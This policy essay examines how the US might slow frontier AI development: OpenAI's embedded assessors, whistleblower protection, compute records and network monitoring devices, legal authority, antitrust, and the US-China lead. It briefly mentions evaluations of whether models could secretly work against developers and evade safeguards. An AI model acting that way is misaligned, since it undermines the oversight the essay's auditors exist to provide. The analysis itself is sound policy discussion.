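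Evaluators also become targets for spies. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An organisation with access to several frontier companies would hold secrets that many governments want, so some of the companies' caution is reasonable.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI named four organisations on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the task, they can get access to source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and monitoring systems, and can talk to researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

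| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with restrictions on publishing what employees say |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about models used only inside the company |
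| Goodfire | Study models' inner workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives managers a say over the evidence most likely to embarrass them.

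In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of assessors but argues that their access is nothing like an employee's. The projects are short, the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired also see the terms as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why these negotiations were happening when Altman had already made the commitment.

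The three have a dispute with their former employer, but the published terms support them. The terms are even less suited to regulating pace. None of the four tasks covers how OpenAI divides its compute, when its training runs start or which models help build the next one, so all four assessors could do excellent work without finding out whether the company had slowed down.

### What employees can safely report

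The dismissals may also discourage whistleblowers. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed the researchers for improperly sharing information while working with outsiders on safety. Whether or not OpenAI was right, the researchers' former colleagues may now hesitate to talk to an evaluator.

The law protects some disclosures. California's SB 53 forbids large developers from retaliating against employees who work on critical safety risks and report a catastrophic danger or a violation of that law. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law. An employee who reported that Anthropic had broken its voluntary 14-day rule might have no protection, because breaking the rule is not in itself illegal.

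A law on pace would help with this simply by making a breach illegal. Congress could also reward whistleblowers, as it does for securities fraud, where they can receive 10% to 30% of what the government collects in large cases. If a company paid a $20 million penalty, the informant would get between $2 million and $6 million. That might persuade an engineer to risk their career by reporting a breach, but perhaps not if they own company shares worth much more than the reward.

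### Compute records and measuring devices

Data-centre software already records which team used which chips, and an inspector can check a random sample of the entries instead of reading them all. If 2% of the jobs a company labelled as customer work were really research, a random sample of 200 jobs with that label would include at least one false entry 98% of the time. The inspector would still have to recognise that the job was mislabelled, and sampling can't find chips that the company left out of the records.

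Electricity bills can reveal large omissions from a company's declared hardware, but not small ones. A thousand H100s need roughly 1.4 megawatts, including servers and cooling. That would hardly show on the bill of a campus that draws hundreds of megawatts, so an inspector would do better to count the machines.

A device on the network cables can show more directly what the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange data to stay synchronized. Chips that answer customers' questions send much less data between servers. A device that measured this traffic could reveal a secret pretraining run, and one that limited it could make such a run impractical without affecting customers. Reinforcement learning is harder to detect because the model spends much of the run attempting tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use. AI agents doing research are harder still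 to detect because their activity looks even more like that of customers' agents.

Some chips can also produce a signed report of the software they are running, which an inspector can check remotely. Developers could in principle go further and use zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data. For large models, producing these proofs still takes far more computing than the calculation itself.

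The AI Futures Project expects embedded auditors to be enough for domestic rules, provided the government backs them. It thinks companies are unlikely to tamper with their own hardware but a government might, so an international agreement would need devices that are harder to tamper with. It also warns that a badly designed network device could expose users' private conversations. It suggests having AI systems do some of the auditing, because an inspector can wipe an AI's memory afterwards, though someone would first have to make sure that the AI auditor was honest.

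An American rule therefore doesn't have to wait for new chips, but it needs to give inspectors a legal right of entry, because evaluators invited by a company can see only what the company agrees to show them.

### What the president could order

The AI Futures Project's claim that the US government could slow companies down at once is plausible in practice but much more doubtful legally. The group itself says some of its proposals may need approval from Congress, as might an agency with the power to compel audits. The group mentions the Defense Production Act only as a possible way to control the supply of compute.

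Congress passed that act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president put defence orders ahead of other contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities to promote the national defence, which the act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. A government lawyer could argue that computing is one of these services, and that allocating it to customers would protect critical infrastructure from rogue agents.

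A company would have good legal arguments against an order under the Defense Production Act to slow AI development. Presidents have normally used the act to increase production, not to stop an industry from improving its products. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defence needs without serious disruption. Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it.

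Two Supreme Court decisions would help the companies. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills in wartime because Congress had not authorised it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it ruled that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to claim a power of great economic and political importance. Halting frontier AI would surely meet that description, though lawyers disagree about how far the second decision applies to national security.

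The president has stronger legal authority to require information. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to make companies report large training runs, though it didn't limit those runs. Export law is the strongest tool for stopping something quickly, as Anthropic learned in June, and Congress has exempted most export decisions from the usual court review of agency action. But export law covers the transfer of technology to foreigners, and it gives the government no obvious power to stop American employees from training a model in the United States.

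In an emergency, companies might obey a legally doubtful order and sue later, or agree to a request, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. Neither is a reliable basis for a rule that has to last for years. A statute would be a much safer basis, whether it limited the pace of development or only allowed officials to order a shutdown.

### States and courts

States can act without the president. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although farmers in other states raise nearly all of those pigs. California might similarly ban the sale of models trained in breach of a pacing rule. Such a law would have less effect on models that companies never sell.

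Congress could override state laws, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Amodei now wants any federal law to mainly set a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas, as thezvi notes. He also opposes using the law to weaken liability, so a company that followed every rule could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness.

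On November 12, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Boston 25 News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They argue that the companies have no realistic way to prevent the catastrophes their own executives predict (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*).

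The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and accuses the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning harm to public health or to people's enjoyment of their property. To sue under the unfair practices law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) is a good precedent for that argument, because the state's highest court accepted a similar diversion of staff time as a loss.

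The plaintiffs will find it much harder to win the order they want. California judges can decline to act under this law if they would have to settle complex economic policy or do the work of a regulator. A judge would also have to tell the companies exactly what they may not do, which would require a definition of "new AI models", a way to check compliance and a condition for ending the order. The suit may be more useful as a source of evidence, because the plaintiffs could demand internal documents if it survives the early motions.

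State governments have stronger standing, and several want something similar. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The request was still pending in mid-November (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*). Eight states sued OpenAI in October, seeking an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure the models are aligned with human values. California filed a suit in November and cited 80 incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, as evidence of a "loss of control", ITPro reports. Florida's request is the easiest to turn into an order because a judge could appoint a monitor, whereas nobody has a test for alignment with human values that a court could apply.

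### Why competitors can't simply agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without weighing its benefits. Companies can face fines of $100 million or more, executives can face up to ten years in prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

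Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to start a larger training run before July. Customers could complain that the two companies had conspired to deny them a better product, and safety might not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for the public.

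An agreement to slow down research can also be illegal. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled by promising not to do so. AI companies would be delaying a dangerous technology rather than a safeguard, but a court might disregard that difference, because the Supreme Court held in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978) that safety concerns don't justify an agreement to restrict competition.

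The agreements between companies that would slow development most also carry the most legal risk. Companies have more freedom to agree on common tests or standards for evaluators, because courts generally weigh the benefits of such agreements against the harm. They can also lobby together for a law.

Amodei wants the government to give frontier companies antitrust waivers so that they can agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't plan to sue them, but that wouldn't stop lawsuits by states or customers. Congress could pass a full exemption.

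A narrower exemption already exists in section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which remains in force even when other parts of the act expire. The president can invite companies to make a voluntary agreement if conditions may threaten the national defence. The attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. A president could use it for an agreement to pace AI without a new law, though this would be a bolder use of the power.

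Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules. As a smaller competitor he has an interest in saying so, but companies legally allowed to discuss how fast to develop could also drift into discussing prices, or set limits that suit whoever is ahead. Congress could avoid this by setting the limit itself, since companies would then not need to agree on one.

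Altman says OpenAI doesn't have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He is right about anything a company decides alone. Competitors may watch each other and make the same choice, as long as they don't agree to it. Anthropic could delay its own training run without an exemption, but if its chief executive announced that he would extend the delay only if OpenAI matched it, a court might treat the announcement as an offer to make an agreement. Acting alone also leaves each company free to speed up again when a rival does, which is the problem the exemption is supposed to solve.

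### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

The agreement isn't legally binding. Congress did not pass it, and it sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. A company that falsely claimed to be complying might still face action from the Federal Trade Commission for deceptive business practices, or lawsuits from investors over false statements. But a company could avoid that risk by openly withdrawing.

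Even if every company kept to the accord, it would do little to slow AI development, because none of its promises limits training. It contributes mainly to inspection. OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of its commitments under the accord, which are weaker than Altman's earlier promise of employee-level access. A legislator could make the auditing pledge a legal duty and specify how much access auditors must get, which the pledge leaves open.

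### A president who doesn't want to slow down

On the day he signed the accord, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. He fears losing the American lead over China and has encouraged companies to police themselves. But he has also expressed openness to more guardrails, Boston 25 News notes. His term ends in January 2029.

The Democrats' victory in November gives supporters of regulation control of the agenda but not enough votes to override a presidential veto. Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a veto, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat supported the bill. Not every Democrat will, because some want a moratorium and others mainly want audits.

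A majority in Congress can investigate without the president's signature. From January, Democratic committee chairs can call hearings and subpoena training schedules, compute records and the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Companies generally can't refuse a congressional subpoena just because it covers trade secrets, though they can ask a committee to keep them confidential. Congress already gets information from evaluators. For example, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the attack on Hugging Face in September.

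Democrats could also attach AI rules to the budget or the annual defence bill, which a president is reluctant to veto. An inspection law has the best chance of passing this way, because it would build on what six companies have already promised Trump. A limit on training would be much harder to pass.

Even if Congress passed a bill, officials appointed by Trump would carry it out. A Commerce Secretary who opposed a speed limit could set it too high, understaff the inspectors or never impose a fine. Congress could reduce this risk by writing the first limits into the statute and by letting state attorneys general sue companies that break them, as the federal law on children's online privacy does.

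## What happens if only one country slows down

A congressional speed limit on AI development would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. Trump fears that the United States would lose its lead this way, and opponents of many other proposals to regulate pace share his concern. In December 2026, a ChinaTalk writer tested this objection by estimating how Chinese developers would do without American models to learn from. The writer concluded that the United States could slow down and keep its lead more easily than many people think, and so might not need an agreement with China first.

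### How far behind China is

ChinaTalk starts from Epoch AI's figure of about seven months, the average time by which the best Chinese models have trailed American ones on Epoch's Capabilities Index since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The scores also have wide margins of error. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 144.6, but its true score could be from about 141 to 147.

Epoch AI dates each model by its public release, which probably understates the American lead. OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's writer personally estimates that this adds two months to the lead.

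Other estimates of the American lead vary. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index found the lead largely gone, while David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, put it at six to nine months. By late November, China's lag seemed to be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag could reach about nine months, up from between three and six, as Chinese companies lost access to rented chips and to American models' outputs.

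China may be closer to the United States in particular skills. The Chinese company Z.ai said its GLM-5.3 model scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race*. Nobody had independently verified the result, which comes from a single test, but a government worried about cyberattacks would care more about it than about an average.

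These estimates mostly measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. A legislator considering a slowdown needs the second number, which is a forecast and could be much larger than seven months if Chinese companies have kept up by copying.

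### What copying is worth

ChinaTalk cites three figures from the Institute for Progress. The United States has 16 times as much compute as China, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad, and this advantage alone should put it about 13 months ahead. Distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI measured.

There is good evidence that distillation works. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model to train a small model, whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. There is also evidence that Chinese companies use distillation on a large scale. Toner (2026) told the Senate that Anthropic had linked three of them to more than 16 million suspicious interactions through over 24,000 accounts. By September, Anthropic was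 reporting more than 180 million messages in five months from five companies.

But nobody can say with much confidence how many months a given number of messages represents. The Institute for Progress based its estimate partly on experiments like DeepSeek's, in which a company copies its own model with full access to it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also objects to treating the practices of a few accused companies as the whole country's method.

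The compute figure is uncertain too. The Institute for Progress's own report on automated research puts the ratio of US to Chinese compute at 10 to 1 and the US lead at about eight months, and cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation could add about seven more. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a study that projects a ratio of about 11 to 1 if the United States tightens its restrictions. A Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security gives the United States 74% of the world's high-end compute and China 14%, or 5.3 to 1, though it compares countries rather than leading companies.

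ChinaTalk's figures imply a lead of about 3.25 months per doubling of compute, because a 16-fold compute ratio is four doublings. The table applies that rate to the other ratios and uses ChinaTalk's assumption that distillation recovers half of the lead.

| Source of the ratio | American advantage in compute | Lead without distillation | Lead with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | 5.3 to 1 | 7.8 months | 3.9 months |
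| Institute for Progress, own report | 10 to 1 | 10.8 months | 5.4 months |
| Study cited by Anthropic | 11 to 1 | 11.2 months | 5.6 months |
| Institute for Progress, cited by ChinaTalk | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months |

The conversion rate is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years. Errors in the three figures could cancel out, so the close match between ChinaTalk's calculation and the measured lag is weaker evidence than it looks.

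ChinaTalk's writer suspects that China gains more than 6.5 months in total by following. Chinese companies can also buy older training data and practice environments cheaply, and they can read about or steal methods that others have already proved. The writer calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader.

### Limits on inputs and delays to releases

A limit on compute or on the use of AI in research slows the leader directly, but slows followers only to the extent that they depend on the leader. ChinaTalk expects such limits to erase a good part of the American lead, but probably not all of it.

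That seems right for mild limits. Halving the compute that American companies use for capability research would set them back 3.25 months at the rate above. But the AI Futures Project's allocation rule could cut that compute tenfold, which would set them back almost 11 months. If the United States started with a 16-to-1 compute advantage, it would keep a lead of about two months, before accounting for distillation. If the ratio is 10 to 1, it would keep no lead. Chinese companies would have fewer new American abilities to copy, which would slow them down somewhat, but any American lead would still be small.

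A release delay doesn't restrict American research, but it makes companies that are behind wait longer before they can copy a new model. Suppose an American company finishes a model on January 1. A Chinese company can match it seven months after its release by copying it, or 13 months after its completion by working independently, whichever comes first.

| Time the model is held back | American release | Chinese match | True lead | Lead the public sees |
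|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | January 1 | August 1 | 7 months | 7 months |
| 3 months | April 1 | November 1 | 10 months | 7 months |
| 6 months | July 1 | February 1 | 13 months | 7 months |
| 12 months | January 1, a year later | February 1 | 13 months | 1 month |

In this simplified case, a delay of up to six months lengthens the true lead without changing the public one. Beyond six months, the Chinese company is already working alone, so a longer delay can't slow it further and only makes the American company look slower. ChinaTalk concludes more cautiously that release delays would probably preserve the true lead and might lengthen it.

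American companies would keep developing models during a release delay, so delays would do the least of these measures to slow the frontier, even though they best protect the American lead. They would still slow the spread of dangerous abilities to everyone else. MTS Live's *America First* suggests that limits on American models alone might slow progress worldwide, but it presents this as speculation and calls for measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American ones.

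### How much delay a lead can buy

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States currently leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted development. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because China would no longer have new American models and algorithms to follow. ChinaTalk's estimate is similar, at 13 months, but both are judgments about a situation that has never occurred.

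Suppose the estimate of a one-year American lead is right, and that Chinese companies working alone would progress as fast as American companies do without limits. If American companies halted completely, the lead would be gone in 12 months. At half speed it would last 24 months, during which they would make 12 months' progress. At three-quarters speed it would last 48 months, and they would make 36 months' progress. The United States gains 12 months in every case, so a gentler slowdown spreads the delay over a longer period but doesn't increase it.

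Amodei likewise wrote in September that pacing is "limited by the lead that US companies have", and he wants that lead to be as large as possible. Anthropic argued in a May paper that closing loopholes in export controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also argued that a close race would push companies to release models without proper safety work and make governments reluctant to regulate.

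Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that any lead would feel large enough. She asked people in Washington how far ahead the US would have to be before it could slow down, and none had a clear answer. People also keep finding new reasons to worry, such as China's electricity supply, even though it can't make up for the country's shortage of advanced chips. Unless someone specifies how large a lead is enough, trying to "get ahead first" could postpone regulation forever. Congress could set a threshold by requiring the limits to loosen whenever China's measured lag falls below, say, six months.

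### Why the lead might not hold

The best argument against relying on the American lead is that China could erase it overnight by stealing a model's weights, however much compute it lacked. The Institute for Progress believes that well-resourced states can already steal weights and that AI companies can't prevent it. Racing ahead would not help, because China might get each new model shortly after the United States did. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests slowing capabilities while improving security as fast as possible. This could even leave the United States with a larger lead later, but only if security improves before the weights are stolen.

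Methods also spread without theft. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Once OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, several other companies built their own.

Chinese companies have also made important discoveries, especially in efficiency. ChinaTalk argues that American companies adopt these and make more of their own, because they have the chips to run more experiments. This argument is convincing today but would be less so if American companies faced a limit on research compute. A tenfold cut would reduce their advantage in experiments from 16 to 1 to 1.6 to 1, if Chinese companies kept devoting the same share of their chips to research.

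Without American models to copy, Chinese companies might also become more original. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling outside models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Chinese media paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could narrow the gap but would hardly let ByteDance pull ahead.

American companies are already trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data taken by distillers by 90% to 99%. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that simulated attackers recovered a model's hidden reasoning in 54.0% of attempts before the company improved its safeguards, and in 0.2% afterwards. Distillers have other ways to get data. Resellers offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. When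 a model writes code, its actions stay visible even if its reasoning is hidden.

If the defences against copying American models hold, they should widen the American lead, but they also weaken one argument for slowing down alone. Chinese developers who no longer copy those models have no reason to slow down when the models stop improving. Supporters of a unilateral slowdown therefore face a trade-off between a longer American lead and China's dependence on American models.

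Hidden progress makes the effects of a one-sided slowdown harder to judge. American officials can see a Chinese model's public scores but not what its developer is using internally. So far Chinese companies seem to hold back less than American ones, but according to Anthropic's paper, Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models proprietary. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

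The AI Futures Project responds that the United States can speed up again if China gets too close, but that also takes time. Suppose officials need two months to establish that China is catching up and two more to lift the limits, and companies then need four months to train a competitive model. With a 12-month lead and a complete halt, officials would have to start that process after only four months, so the halt could last eight months at most.

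Falling behind could also have worse consequences than it does now. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the Chinese company MiniMax already claims one of its models helped with its own training. If AI takes over most of the research, a company a few months ahead might extend its lead too quickly for others to respond. This is the strongest reason to treat a unilateral slowdown as temporary. On the available estimates, a slowdown could probably provide several months of extra time, perhaps a year, but planning on much more would be reckless.

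### What China has said

With an agreement, the leading country would no longer have to limit how much of its lead it gives up by slowing down. Amodei's third step is a series of agreements with authoritarian governments, starting with bans on narrow uses of AI and ending with a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The early agreements are much easier. A mutual promise not to use AI to design pathogens, for example, would not change which country is ahead. A speed limit would affect the lead, and each country would need proof of what the other was doing inside its laboratories.

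China's public response to Amodei's proposal was hostile. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, called it a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, who leads the consultancy's technology research, thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. In July, President Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain under human control and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

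The American campaign against distillation makes talks harder. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese government rejects the American accusations and has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to contain Chinese AI.

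Anthropic and Noahpinion both think China is more likely to cooperate if the United States is comfortably ahead. A large lead would give American negotiators something to trade. But Chinese officials could reasonably see a limit on the pace of development offered on those terms as a way to keep China permanently in second place, especially if export controls stayed in force.

The US and Chinese governments announced an AI dialogue in September, around the time of Xi's visit to Washington, and planned to start it in November. The Institute for Progress recommends using it to write common guidelines for managing automated research and to discuss which verification technologies each side would accept. The guidelines would have a precedent in the voluntary safety commitments that companies from both countries signed in Seoul in 2024, but would not oblige anyone to slow down. Even sharing information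 may be difficult, because Trivium China expects Beijing to respond to a serious AI incident as it did to COVID-19, by withholding information about what happened.

### More time, and a more dangerous ending

The AI Futures Project estimates that an international agreement could provide years, possibly decades, of extra time, compared with at most about a year if the United States slowed down alone. Countries in the agreement would not have to speed up because another was catching up. Regulators would also have time to test and correct difficult rules, such as limits based on risk assessments.

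However, the longer an agreement lasts, the more unused capacity builds up. The group calls this "dry tinder". Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and its companies use half of them for capability research. An agreement cuts that to 5,000 chips for five years, while the country's total doubles every year, reaching 3.2 million. If the agreement then collapses and companies again use half the country's chips for capability research, they go from using 5,000 to 1.6 million, a 320-fold increase.

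At ChinaTalk's rate of 3.25 months per doubling, that increase equals about 27 months of progress. The rate may not hold for so large an increase, but companies could make much of that progress in the time it takes to run the experiments and train a model. After five quiet years, society would go through a faster transition than the one the agreement was meant to prevent. A one-year American slowdown carries less of this risk because chips have less time to accumulate.

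A hasty agreement could collapse easily. The AI Futures Project thinks that, without reliable ways to check how each side uses its chips, the two countries might have to switch most of them off. The idle chips would still be available if the agreement failed. Each government would know that the first to restart its chips would gain an advantage, so a rumour that the other was preparing to leave could end the agreement.

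One remedy is to limit the number of chips as well as their use. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would do this by restricting research into better chips and chipmaking. This leaves less computing power to switch back on if an agreement ends but, like a construction freeze, it also holds back harmless uses of AI. The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which both sides' chips would be destroyed if the agreement ended. That would remove the advantage of restarting first, provided each government believed the other's chips would be destroyed.
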